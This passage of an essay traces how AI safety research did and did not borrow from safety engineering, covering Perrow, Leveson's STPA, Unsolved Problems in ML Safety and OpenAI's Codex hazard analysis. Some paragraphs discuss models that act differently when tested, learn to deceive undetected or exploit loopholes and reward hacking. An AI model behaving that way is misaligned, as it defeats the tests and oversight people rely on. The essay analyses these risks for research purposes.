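Their first case is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. They rate its movement as moderately coupled because it constantly senses and maps the room, and its interactions as moderately complex because its owner may not understand its path, which makes the risk medium. They put the maximum damage at a few hundred dollars, since an intruder who took control of the Roomba might knock over some furniture or drive the robot down the stairs.

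After Williams and Yampolskiy had written this, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to help. In a footnote, the two admit that the harm was worse than anything they had expected. STPA requires the analyst to look for situations in which running the brushes is unsafe, so it might have caught this hazard, but only if the analyst knew that some people sleep on the floor.

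The remedy is less convincing than the risk rating. For any system at medium risk or above, they recommend reducing the complexity around the AI and adding centralised control, which they say should move the system towards the bottom left of the table. But they also report Perrow's view that centralising an organisation makes it less complex and more tightly coupled. If the same is true of the Roomba, it moves one column left and one row up, and its risk is still medium.

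They also analyse HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They rate the ship's life support as highly coupled and moderately complex, so the risk is high. A second table estimates damage from how much energy a system contains and how poorly people understand the technology. Life support scores low on both, which implies low damage, yet they list the maximum damage as the lives of all the astronauts. Energy is a sensible guide to harm in a chemical plant, but a poor one when a computer can kill people by withholding air.

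The paper follows Shrivastava and colleagues in reconciling Perrow with the high reliability researchers by looking at how organisations change over time. An organisation can run safely for years while its staff gradually drift from written procedure, because their shortcuts work. These shortcuts loosen the coupling between what one team does and what the next expects. When an emergency then forces the teams to work closely together again, they find they no longer can. The scoring scheme has no entry for drift, so a laboratory whose staff had stopped following its release procedure could get the same score as one that still followed it.

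Even so, Williams and Yampolskiy used Perrow's work as a method. Perrow left no worksheet, so they assembled one and published the results, which lets readers find the mistakes in it.

### Five references out of 210

Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) to revise and expand *Concrete Problems* five years later. Schulman and Steinhardt had co-written the earlier paper. Hendrycks and Steinhardt were at Berkeley, and Carlini was at Google.

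The table below sorts the 210 references under the headings used earlier for *Concrete Problems* and includes that paper's totals alongside. The last three rows are new.

| Category | Entries in *Unsolved Problems* | Total | *Concrete Problems* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, accident theory, safety cases | 48, 55, 121, 144, 166 | 5 | 0 |
| Formal verification and reachability | 17, 38, 117, 146 | 4 | 7 |
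| Control theory and operations research | None | 0 | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 66, 103, 150, 155, 190, 193 | 6 | 7 |
| AI risk and alignment, including critics | 1, 5, 19, 24, 36, 40, 43, 44, 49, 56, 69, 70, 76, 83, 91, 93, 99, 101, 106, 120, 122, 123, 127, 154, 159, 170, 171, 184, 191 | 29 | 29 |
| Privacy, fairness, jobs, law and weapons | 2, 3, 12, 16, 25, 28, 39, 46, 72, 153, 162, 209, 210 | 13 | 13 |
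| Security of machine learning | 8, 10, 15, 21, 29, 30, 31, 35, 41, 51, 61, 63, 67, 90, 97, 98, 112, 125, 140, 142, 151, 156, 158, 160, 172, 173, 177, 179, 188, 189, 194, 195, 198, 201, 202, 203, 206, 207, 208 | 39 | 8 |
| Looking inside neural networks | 62, 163 | 2 | 4 |
| Economics and econometrics | 26, 53, 64, 65, 94, 100, 126, 141 | 8 | 7 |
| Economic sociology | None | 0 | 1 |
| Other machine learning, statistics and computing | All remaining numbers | 59 | 89 |
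| Accident reports and safety research from other fields | 42, 54, 74, 110, 174, 192 | 6 | No separate row |
| Ordinary computer security | 4, 6, 27, 33, 47, 71, 89, 114, 115, 134, 136, 138, 161, 165, 168 | 15 | No separate row |
| Philosophy, human sciences and popular books | 20, 22, 57, 59, 92, 96, 105, 116, 132, 135, 148, 149, 152, 164, 167, 169, 175, 176, 180, 182, 183, 186, 199, 200 | 24 | No separate row |

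Some of these entries could be classified differently. Entry 57, John Gall's *Systemantics*, is about how systems fail, so a generous reader might put it in the top row. The four verification papers could count as security because they prove that small changes to an input can't fool a network.

The top row is no longer empty, but it holds only about 2% of the list. Security, Carlini's field, grew the most.

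The paper cites Frola and Miller's 1984 report on system safety in aircraft acquisition (entry 55) and Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (entry 121) for one statistic, that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. The authors probably found the older report through Leveson's book, judging by how the sentence cites the two works.

Hendrycks and his co-authors cite Leveson's book only for the statistic, which they use to argue that safety research should start soon. A safety engineer would agree, and would add that hazard analysis should start before there is a design. In the same book, Leveson complains that traditional techniques need a fairly detailed model of the system, and she wants approaches that work at the concept stage.

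Entry 166, a textbook on FMEA, is the list's only manual for one of the older hazard analyses. It is cited as an example of a method that did not carry over to software. Entries 121 and 166 are both method citations on the three-level scale, though the citation of 166 is critical of the method.

The reference list also omits the sources of some ideas the paper uses. One figure is a "Swiss cheese" diagram, in which each layer of protection has holes and an accident gets through only when the holes line up. James Reason, the psychologist who made that model famous, isn't in the references. Neither is Perrow, although the text mentions Three Mile Island, the reactor accident at the centre of his book. Both ideas had become common enough for people to use them without knowing or citing their sources.

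### What counts as a hazard

The four areas in *Unsolved Problems* are robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety". The paper explains three of them in terms of hazards. Robustness means withstanding hazards, monitoring means identifying them, and systemic safety means reducing those that come from the setting in which people use a system.

Hendrycks and colleagues define a hazard as a factor with the potential to cause harm, and roughly

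$$\text{risk} = \text{prevalence} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{harmful effect}.$$

Their example is a wet floor. A fan that dries it twice as fast halves the first factor, and a warning sign that keeps half the people away halves the second, so together they cut the risk to a quarter. This definition of risk is usable. A wet floor would also be a hazard in Leveson's sense, but she defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints.

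An appendix then names five abstract hazards: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, emergence, long tails, and adversaries and deception. A table marks which research problems help with which hazards. It looks a little like a hazard analyst's worksheet, but the paper only mentions hazard analysis here and doesn't apply it. An analyst can turn "the patient's glucose is low and the pump is giving insulin" into a rule for the pump, but can't do the same with "unknown unknowns" because it doesn't describe a state of any system. The table is useful for choosing a research topic, which is what the authors wanted.

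They cover organisations better than *Concrete Problems* did. They blame competition for the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, and say the company took shortcuts on safety and pressured inspectors. They cite three official documents on the aircraft, including a report by American investigators on the assumptions behind Boeing's safety assessment and how pilots cope with several alerts at once. None of this would fit the 2016 paper's definition of an accident, which required a machine learning mistake.

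Their remedies, however, are mostly machine learning. They draw on the literature on high reliability organisations, which found that operators of nuclear plants and aircraft carriers depend on early warnings, and conclude that researchers should build better anomaly detectors (programs that flag unusual inputs or behaviour) that raise few false alarms. Their main source for this is entry 144 in the reference list, a chapter on "preoccupation with failure" from *Managing the Unexpected*, listed without the names of its authors, Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe.

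They are right about false alarms. In a hypothetical system where one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a detector that flags 99% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones would raise 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones per million requests. An operator who checked every alarm would find that about 99 in 100 were false.

Shah's summary had included a case in which staff at one plant took 31 minutes to respond to a gas alarm. The investigators said they could find no clear reason for the delay except that earlier alarms had come from minor leaks, and Leveson pointed out that those earlier alarms were the reason. A better detector would have helped the staff, and so would a manager who asked why everyone had stopped reacting. Weick and Sutcliffe study this organisational half of the problem, which is mostly lost when the idea becomes a specification for a detector.

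Hendrycks and his co-authors made this choice because they "expect most readers are technical ML researchers", so they concentrate on research that such readers can do. For systemic safety, that means using machine learning to find software flaws and to improve political leaders' forecasts. They also say that policy and governance work is integral to safe deployment. This is some of the best direct evidence on why borrowed ideas changed, because it shows that the authors knew about the organisational problem but wrote for people trained to solve technical ones.

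Other readers went directly to the literature on organisations. In 2022 a LessWrong writer spent about ten hours studying high reliability organisations after conversations with Andrew Critch, whose survey of AI research for existential safety is in the 2021 reference list. The writer thought the literature had at least some useful lessons for AI companies. Ten hours is enough to pick up the principles, but it is little time for a literature that sociologists had been building since the 1980s.

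### From hardware to software to machine learning

*Unsolved Problems* also argues that AI researchers need more than the older safety methods. Engineers developed their first safety methods for electromechanical hardware, and these did not generalise to the new problems that software raised. The paper concludes that people should expect software safety methods not to generalise to machine learning either.

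They list several differences to support this. A learned system's behaviour comes from weights that nobody can read. It has no neat modules, so errors are hard to locate, and programmers can't remove them with a short patch. Testers can only try particular cases, which tells them little about cases they haven't tried. New abilities can appear as a model grows, as when GPT-3 learned arithmetic without explicit training in it, and future systems may act more like agents.

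Leveson accepts and even strengthens the first step. Writing in 2026 about industrial safety in general, she says that no attempt to extend the traditional hazard analyses to software has succeeded in practice. Her reason is that software can cause a loss without anything failing, as the Mars Polar Lander illustrates.

She reaches a different conclusion, keeping the old assumptions about what causes accidents and adding to them. She thinks AI will worsen the problems people already have supervising automation, which gives little reason to replace those assumptions.

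This matters for the second step because the move from hardware to software is only one precedent, and its results were mixed. The engineers' procedures did not survive the move, but they kept their habit of starting from the loss, writing down the dangerous states and working out what could lead to each one, and STPA came out of that habit. If machine learning repeats the pattern, AI researchers should expect to need new procedures and to find the old discipline a good source of them.

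Another weakness in the evidence for the second step is that the paper doesn't name any software safety method that people had tried on machine learning and found inadequate. The only hazard analysis it cites as having failed to generalise is FMEA, which dates from the hardware era. It cites Leveson's book but doesn't discuss the book's method, STPA, which was designed for systems full of software. Most of the differences it lists concern the inside of the network. These are a serious problem for people who inspect code or prove theorems about it, but STPA's first three steps treat the controller almost as a black box.

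New abilities are a harder case. A list of everything a model can do in March may be incomplete by June because users have discovered another ability. For changes of this kind, Leveson advises writing down the assumptions behind an analysis and watching for signs that they no longer hold. For a chatbot, one assumption might be "this model can't write a working computer virus", and a monthly test would show when the analysis needed redoing. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend much the same tests, under the heading of hidden functionality, and these would complement Leveson's written assumptions.

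Deception is an even harder problem. The paper describes digital organisms that evolved to detect when researchers were testing them, "play dead" during the test, and behave differently afterward. Volkswagen designed cars that did something similar in emissions tests. An STPA analyst can write down "the test results look safe but the model isn't", but the usual remedy is a second source of feedback, and a capable model might learn to fool that too. STPA can show where a deceptive model would do the most damage, but people still have to invent a way to detect the deception.

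The argument supports new research but gives little reason to ignore the old. The paper concludes only that people cannot rely "exclusively" on earlier engineering practice, which Leveson could accept. But a reader who missed the word "exclusively" would think that hazard analysis belonged to an earlier era, and nothing else in the paper would send that reader to Leveson's chapter 8. People could have tested in 2021 whether STPA works on machine learning, and a few years later they did, in work such as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025).

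### A form to fill in

Hendrycks returned to safety engineering in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), written with Mantas Mazeika ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The paper begins by reviewing ideas from hazard analysis and systems safety, including Leveson's, and recommends them to AI researchers as time-tested. This is a method citation, and much more favorable than the reference to FMEA a year earlier. Hendrycks's course on machine learning safety led zeshen to Leveson's book, so at least one person's reading was now reaching newcomers to the field.

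Hendrycks and Mazeika also propose an "x-risk sheet" for researchers to attach to their papers. Researchers would use it to explain how their work is meant to reduce existential risk and whether it would also make AI systems more capable in general. Like a hazard analyst's worksheet, it requires people to answer questions they might prefer to skip. But it examines a piece of research, and a researcher can complete it without drawing a control structure or finding one unsafe control action.

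## How few safety engineers worked on AI safety, and why

Two programmes that trained newcomers to AI safety published figures about their participants, but the figures don't show how many had been safety engineers. One is MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reports that 88% of that summer's 60 scholars had at least a bachelor's degree and 13%, or about eight people, had a doctorate. These figures don't show what subjects the scholars had studied.

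The other is AI Safety Camp, whose participants work in small teams for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research to assess it. Arb surveyed 24 participants and traced the publications of 101, of whom 21 had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp. Arb then set aside people who already had research experience in AI or related fields, and judged that the camp had plausibly changed the careers of eight. It wanted to know whether the camp produced new researchers, so it had little reason to ask whether participants had worked in safety engineering. Nobody recorded how many safety engineers took part in either programme, so either could have had several.

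Among eleven researchers interviewed when Dan Hendrycks was still a doctoral student, the most common subjects of study were computer science and mathematics. All eleven knew the rationalist community or effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that counts existential risk from AI among its main concerns. Some had entered the field from data science, neuroscience or a job at Google. The interviewer warned that this wasn't a random sample, and eleven people are too few to rule out other backgrounds.

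Perhaps more tellingly, they advised newcomers to learn linear algebra, probability and calculus, and to practice training models. For people who preferred theory, Ramana Kumar added economics, parts of psychology and philosophy, and cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Cybernetics is closely related to the systems theory behind Leveson's work, but Kumar suggested it as a source of clues for a theory of agency or control, not as a way to study accidents.

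The best evidence of a shortage comes from people who knew both fields. Aryeh Englander, who trained in mathematics, studies AI risk at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. In *Talk* (Englander, 2020), he wrote that he kept meeting AI safety researchers who knew the related work in computer science but had not heard of the safety engineers working on AI. He thought the engineers' community was much larger and better established, but said that until recently it had hardly acknowledged AI safety research either.

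Francis Rhys Ward had worked in the University of York's programme on assuring autonomous systems and was about to start a doctorate at Imperial College London. His *A tale of two research communities* (University of York, 2020) describes engineers who set safety requirements for a system and gather evidence that it meets them, and AI safety researchers who worked on decision theory and the goals of powerful machines. Ward had seen Englander's talk, so their accounts aren't fully independent. Neither of them counted the safety engineers in AI safety, but it would be odd for both to describe two separate communities if there had been many.

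### A military standard at OpenAI

Heidy Khlaaf is the clearest exception, and her case shows how hard it would be to count safety engineers. She has a first degree in computer science and philosophy and a doctorate in computer science, according to a profile by the Oeko-Institut, a German research institute. Her thesis was on formal verification. By 2019 she was a consultant at Adelard, where she evaluated safety-critical systems, according to a USENIX speaker's note. The AI Now Institute credits her with leading safety audits of systems from drones to large nuclear power plants (*Heidy Khlaaf*). She seems to have become a safety engineer on the job, so a count based on degrees would have listed her as a computer scientist.

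At OpenAI, Khlaaf led the safety evaluation of Codex, a language model that writes computer code. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. One of her four co-authors, Joshua Achiam, had complained the year before about colleagues rejecting other fields' safety practices.

Khlaaf and her co-authors started by finding out what Codex could do. An ordinary risk assessment assumes that engineers already know what a system does and roughly how it breaks, as they do with an insulin pump, but nobody knew this about Codex. They adapted measures of difficulty from formal specifications, such as how many interdependent variables a task involves. Codex could handle two or three variables but struggled with four or more. It never correctly wrote code in which several processes had to run at once without interfering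 with each other. It also couldn't design a whole system from high-level requirements, such as those for an aircraft.

Next they defined four losses: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discriminatory harm, and errors of judgement that make people's lives worse. They listed where hazards might come from, including the uses people made of the model, its alignment with users' intentions, its documentation and export law. They then gave each hazard a number for severity and a letter for probability. The letters came from the 2012 version of the American military standard for system safety, a descendant of the 1969 one. Together, the number and letter determine what the company should do:

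| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| Critical (2) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| Major (3) | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
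| Minor (4) | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means that the company must stop operations and fix the problem immediately. "Undesirable" means that upper management must decide whether to accept the risk.

If a programmer asks Codex to improve code that already contains a bug, Codex may add more bugs, and the programmer's users may end up with an insecure product. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this hazard 2B, which is unacceptable. They expected their proposed controls, which included automatic security checks on the code, to lower the rating to 2C. That is still undesirable, so a senior manager would have to take responsibility for it, whereas no manager has to sign off on a score on a benchmark (a standard test that researchers use to compare models).

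Another row, on people using Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems, is less convincing. It is rated 1E because Codex was not capable enough, and 3E with controls such as a limit on how often people can query the model. That change means the event is less severe but just as improbable. A query limit might make a weapon harder to build, but it wouldn't make the finished weapon less deadly. The limit should have changed the letter, which stands for likelihood, but the letter was already at the bottom of the scale.

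Readers can find that kind of mistake because the authors showed their work, and the paper counts as method use on the three-level scale. The example is small, though, because they printed three rows as an illustration and summarised other hazards in lists. They also admitted that nobody yet knew how far each control would lower a rating. They cited Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (which they dated 2016, a third date for the same book) for further reading on hazard analysis, but didn't carry out STPA.

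The paper shows that one experienced safety engineer, working with willing colleagues, could adapt a decades-old procedure to a new language model by 2022. Her biography at the AI Now Institute, her employer, calls the framework a de facto methodology across AI laboratories, but it names no laboratory except OpenAI.

### "Not technical enough"

Khlaaf and her colleagues wanted people with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law to do such analyses together. Few AI companies seem to have worked that way. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) approached 37 people through personal connections and referrals. Eight agreed to half-hour interviews, including the safety lead at a large self-driving car company, the co-founder of a startup, a research scientist at a large software company, three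 consultants and a professor who taught AI software engineering.

One systems engineer was frustrated that other engineers didn't always share details with the safety team, because they thought the team was not "technical enough". Another interviewee said that a designer usually missed conversations about hazards because he didn't have "AI" in his job title. These are only two anecdotes, and neither is about a laboratory working on long-term AI risk. But they suggest that hiring a safety engineer might not have been enough, since safety engineers depend on what colleagues are willing to explain.

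Only one of the eight described a formal company process for tracking hazards. Another had invented a new hazard analysis and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking but found the method too complicated for its schedule. One consultant's client had trouble training staff in STPA. One of the more hopeful stories was about a company that let employees write papers about possible failures and paid them a bonus if a failure they had described happened.

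Some organisations had avoided looking for hazards because they might be blamed for the ones they found. The same worry may have affected the study. Two participants asked to see the questions in advance so they could get approval to talk, and Martelaro and colleagues suspected that fear of liability helped explain the low response. If so, the people who agreed to talk probably came from companies less worried about liability.

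### Would better training have helped?

Three cases fit the idea that researchers' backgrounds, including what they studied, influence what they cite. Steinhardt's knowledge of econometrics and Alemzadeh's knowledge of accident reports show in papers they co-wrote, and Khlaaf brought a military standard to OpenAI.

The professor in Martelaro's study taught fault tree analysis but saw no evidence that students used it afterwards, presumably because their jobs didn't require it. Similarly, what Khlaaf brought to OpenAI came more from her years as a consultant than from the subject of her degrees.

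One engineer with the right background still doubted the methods. A former ExxonMobil refinery engineer who specialized in equipment failure and risk assessment wrote MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025). The highest risk a well-run plant routinely accepts from any one source, the engineer explains, is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. For human extinction from AI, the engineer uses the median estimate from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. The engineer admits that the plant figure is a yearly risk from a single source, while the AI figure covers a whole field, but after almost any adjustment the AI risk would still be high enough for an oil company to shut down a plant.

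Reliability engineering also supplied the distinction between evident and hidden failures. A flat tyre on a moving car is evident, while a flat spare may stay hidden until the driver needs it. If a laboratory has a test that detects when a model deceives people, training the model to pass that test may only teach it to deceive without getting caught, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. Few people from machine learning or philosophy would have used spare tyres and stuck valves to explain this.

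Yet the same engineer thinks traditional risk assessment "mostly" fails when it comes to the long-term effects of AI smarter than people. Refinery engineers estimate probabilities from decades of records and detailed models of cause and effect, and nobody has either for superintelligence. The engineer would prefer an international agreement not to build it. This engineer drew on different examples and had a different sense of what risk is tolerable because of their training, but came to much the same doubt about engineering methods that Yampolskiy and Fox had reached without it. If the field had been full of refinery engineers, they might have written more about industrial equipment but still published few hazard analyses.

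### Forums, friends and conferences

Another explanation is that the field recruited in places where safety engineers seldom went. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a small community where people often hire people they know and donors close to effective altruism fund many of the training programmes, including MATS. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his team, said it was much easier to take somebody he already knew than a random person from the internet. That preference would have put a safety engineer at Boeing who had never posted on LessWrong at a disadvantage.

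Altair was talking about recent hiring, but earlier recruits seem to have arrived by similar routes. Several of the eleven researchers had joined through fellowships at MIRI or internships at an AI safety centre in Berkeley, often after reading Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

Recruitment can explain why so few safety engineers worked on AI safety, but it can't explain what researchers already in the field did with what they knew about safety engineering. Muehlhauser had interviewed nine specialists and published their answers on MIRI's blog, and Achiam was recommending Leveson's book while working at OpenAI, so their colleagues could have read safety engineers' work without hiring any.

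Part of the field also had little to do with academic publishing. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, had urged researchers outside universities and the big laboratories to write up their work for machine learning conferences and journals. In 2023 he posted a stylised account of these conversations, from which Transformer draws three reasons for not publishing. The researchers in it said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

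Krueger answered the first reason by saying that researchers couldn't know which strangers had useful expertise. He also suspected, cynically by his own account, that not publishing protected researchers from competition, because anyone interested in a topic had to come to them. Others replied that formatting a paper and getting it through review took time from research, and that readers could find forum posts easily enough, though this last point may hold only for readers who already know the forum. All three reasons would apply more strongly to safety engineering journals, whose editors and readers these researchers were even less likely to know.

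Researchers who did publish had a different reason to leave hazard analysis out. One person who replied to Krueger had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, and some said they couldn't judge work with so little connection to code and mathematics. A hazard table usually contains no code or mathematics either. Hendrycks and his co-authors had likewise chosen problems for technical readers in 2021. An algorithm with a better benchmark score is easier to turn into a conference paper than a list of ways a hospital might misuse a model, which technical reviewers would find hard to assess.

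These incentives can't have had much effect on people who ignored conferences, though. LessWrong had no page limit and no reviewers, so anybody could have posted a hazard table with two hundred rows. If conference reviewers had been the main obstacle, hazard analyses should have been more common on the forums than in conference papers, but the LessWrong commenter who asked for an attempt to apply Leveson's methods to AI risk had never seen one.

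### Nobody asked for a safety case

Companies mostly do hazard analysis because someone requires it. Interviewees in Martelaro's study said that formal processes were mainly for regulated industries such as aerospace and finance, and Martelaro and colleagues cite earlier research on safety professionals that reached a similar view. The discipline's history also supports this, since Minuteman got its system safety programme through a contract.

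Peter Ladkin, a specialist in safety-related computer systems, expects technical standards to govern the use of AI in such systems. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2024) wrote that standards backed by law govern how companies use digital technology in safety-related systems, and he saw no reason why AI components should be different.

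A company that must produce a safety case hires people who can write one, and they bring their books and standards with them. AI laboratories had no such obligation during most of this period, which could explain the shortage of safety engineers even if nobody was prejudiced against them. This also fits the experience of the professor's students, who had learned a method that their employers might never have required.

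The explanation works less well for individuals, because regulators can require a company to complete a hazard table but have little influence over what researchers find interesting. MIRI's mathematicians had no product to certify, and no regulator required them to study Löb's theorem. Williams and Yampolskiy were not required to read Perrow either, and OpenAI's analysis of Codex also seems to have been voluntary.

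### Systems nobody can specify

AI safety researchers may also have had a good reason not to use safety engineering methods. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replies to Achiam's complaint. Byrnes isn't a safety engineer, but from 2015 to 2021 he was a physicist at a firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument that had to work inside the sun's corona.

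Those colleagues knew what each device was for. A sensor had to report a measurement every so many milliseconds, with noise below a stated limit, across a stated range of temperature and vibration. They could therefore model it, test it and compare the results with the model. Byrnes contrasts this with an AI that founds and runs a company as well as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for running Amazon's cloud computing business, because nobody had thought of such a business. Such an AI would be valuable because it did things its makers hadn't imagined.

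One reader answered with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An analyst using STPA needs to specify only the outcomes to prevent and the states in which something outside the system could cause them, rather than everything the system should do. For example, if lightning mustn't strike a device, the hazardous state is being outdoors in a thunderstorm, and engineers can design against that without knowing what else the device will do.

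Byrnes had considered a similar objection. He argues that a clever AI that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the AI reliably obeys their spirit, he says, the list needs only one item, "Don't do bad things." This is a serious problem for rules that the AI must follow, but a safety constraint can also apply to the people around the system. For example, the rule "The company must not let an untested model change its own training code" restricts the company, and an auditor could check compliance. Companies also look for loopholes, but regulators have long experience dealing with this.

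Byrnes wants AI developers to be at least as careful as his old colleagues, whose practices he calls the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time. But he says he doesn't know how to apply those practices to an AI of this kind.

Byrnes's argument is about AI that didn't exist before 2023. It applies much less to a language model with known limits, and Khlaaf and colleagues had found a partial answer for Codex, which was to measure what the model could do, write the analysis for those abilities, and measure again as the model improved. Byrnes was also writing in 2026. He gives a good reason for doubting the methods, but people may have ignored the subject simply because they never came across it. Yampolskiy and Fox are better evidence that such doubts were influential early on, because they published their own doubts about constraints at the time.

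### The engineers' side

The engineers themselves caused some of the distance. When Les Chambers, another member of the mailing list, complained that AI companies were ignoring fifty years of work on safety-critical systems, Ladkin's reply was mostly about his own colleagues. He wrote that some who knew little computer science, let alone AI, had made themselves "experts" on AI and functional safety, the branch of the field that deals with safety-related control systems, and were lecturing on it at conferences. Nobody he knew was even modestly familiar with the range of techniques in Stuart Russell's standard textbook on AI.

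Many engineers couldn't tell a language model from the neural networks that NASA had been demonstrating in flight control for about three decades. He compared them to people who explain how to build a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine, without knowing how to parse a language. He made this comparison in 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release. Engineers probably knew no more about AI in 2014, when they had less reason to learn about it.

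Safety engineers also disagreed about which harms their field should cover. Habli and McDermid (2024), writing in the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, asked whether their community could realistically widen its idea of safety to include the moral, social and economic harms of AI. Khlaaf and her co-authors had done so two years earlier, when they included discrimination and manipulation in their list of losses.

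In a post on an effective altruism forum, a practising system safety engineer who worries about existential risk from AI criticised both system safety and AI safety. In talks with certain AI organisations, the engineer had always met serious scepticism about whether system safety applied to their problems, and a preference for the usual techniques of computer science. But the engineer also wrote that many safety professionals refuse to recognise AI risk as a problem at all, and that many assume their existing frameworks will carry over cleanly. In the engineer's view, AI safety researchers are right to reject that assumption, but some also reject everything safety engineers know about assurance and governance.

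The post describes work that both groups would recognise. The engineer's team was writing requirements for an autonomous system with a goal to pursue, and began to question their sanity as they saw how many ways the system could abuse any value they hadn't fully specified. *Concrete Problems* calls much the same problem reward hacking.

The engineer's account is first-hand, but the engineer doesn't name the organisations or say when the talks took place. The post mentions responsible scaling policies, which AI companies began to publish in 2023, so some of this scepticism may be more recent than the work it would help to explain. Safety engineers' lack of interest in AI may well explain why so few of them applied for jobs in AI safety, but AI safety researchers could have read Leveson's *Safeware*, in print since 1995, without their help.

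## What critics charged and what citation studies measured, 2020 to 2026

From 2020 onwards, several critics complained that AI safety researchers had ignored accident researchers. Over the same years, other researchers began to count the AI safety field's papers, topics and collaborations. The critics argued mostly from individual cases, and the counts mostly did not cover the use of accident research, so the complaint is easier to support with examples than with data.

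### Real cases for the 2016 problems

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases of three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had described. They wrote it as a workshop paper at New York University's AI Now Institute, and Dobbe dates it to 2020 in his later work.

| Problem | Real case | What went wrong, by their account |
|---|---|---|
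| Safe exploration | An Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 | Managers could check on the car's operators but rarely did |
| Safe exploration | A Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida in 2016 | The driver relied on the system too much, and the car did too little to keep him attentive |
| Negative side effects | Netflix exposed customers' viewing records in a public competition | The company gained better recommendations and the customers lost privacy |
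| Scalable oversight | A Texas cancer centre invested $62 million in an adviser built on IBM's Watson | Watson learned from guidelines and journals, not patients' records, and couldn't adapt to a new drug with few results |

The Uber case is the strongest. Reporters concentrated on the software, which hadn't recognised a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Companies test cars because the software isn't finished, so everyone expected it to fail sometimes, and Uber had put a person in the car for that reason. That person was looking at a phone, which Uber's managers had a way to notice. American investigators officially attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture", which none of the five problems covers.

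The other cases fit less well. Watson had trouble because its training material hadn't kept up with changes in medicine, which sounds more like distributional shift, a problem that Raji and Dobbe didn't examine. Netflix chose to run its competition, so calling the result an accident is a stretch. Four cases that two critics selected can show that the 2016 vocabulary misses some causes, but not how often.

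Raji and Dobbe's own reference list has 36 entries and cites neither Leveson nor Perrow. It includes four documents from the crash investigators, two papers on safety assurance and a classic article on how people misuse automation. Dobbe has a master's degree in systems and control, according to the biographical note in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe 2025), and by 2022 he had written a chapter in Leveson's honour. He may have discovered her work in between, but anyone who had judged his knowledge of the discipline from the earlier list would probably have been wrong.

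### What Dobbe and Ahmed thought was missing

In that chapter, Dobbe widened the complaint from one paper to the AI literature and to policy proposals, but his support for it is thin. He cites only *Concrete Problems* as an example of how work on "AI safety" has concentrated on technical components. He also describes his paper with Raji as a study of predictive policing, but predictive policing doesn't appear in the posted version, so he may have been remembering an earlier draft.

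Dobbe is more convincing when he shows what the older discipline could add. Following Leveson, he lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and a model of the process it controls. He then applies the list to a Dutch scandal in which officials, partly using a system that scored people for risk, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. By his account, the system used inputs it should never have had. It also had no model of what a false accusation does to a family, and its goal included no safeguard against one.

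An analyst could turn this into a rule, for example that officials must not reclaim money because of a risk score until the family has had a chance to contest it. Dobbe doesn't write such a rule. He sorts the failures under the four conditions but doesn't go through the possible control actions one by one, so his treatment of the case falls between method citation and method use.

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy studied what the center called the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, which means roughly how its members decide what counts as knowledge. They examined online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that the community had settled on a narrow set of technical solutions that "do not engage with work that falls outside" its ideological and disciplinary boundaries.

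This is the most ambitious version of the charge because it also offers a cause. It holds that newcomers read the forums, take the recommended courses, join a laboratory and write the next round of posts without anyone giving them a textbook on hazard analysis. That agrees with what Altair and Krueger reported about hiring and publishing, but it is false as a claim without exceptions. Muehlhauser interviewed engineers for MIRI, Shah summarised Leveson for his newsletter, and Hendrycks taught a course that led at least one student to Leveson's book. Ahmed and her colleagues also chose to study places where members of the community talk mainly to one another, which made insularity easy to find.

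### "Reinvented from scratch"

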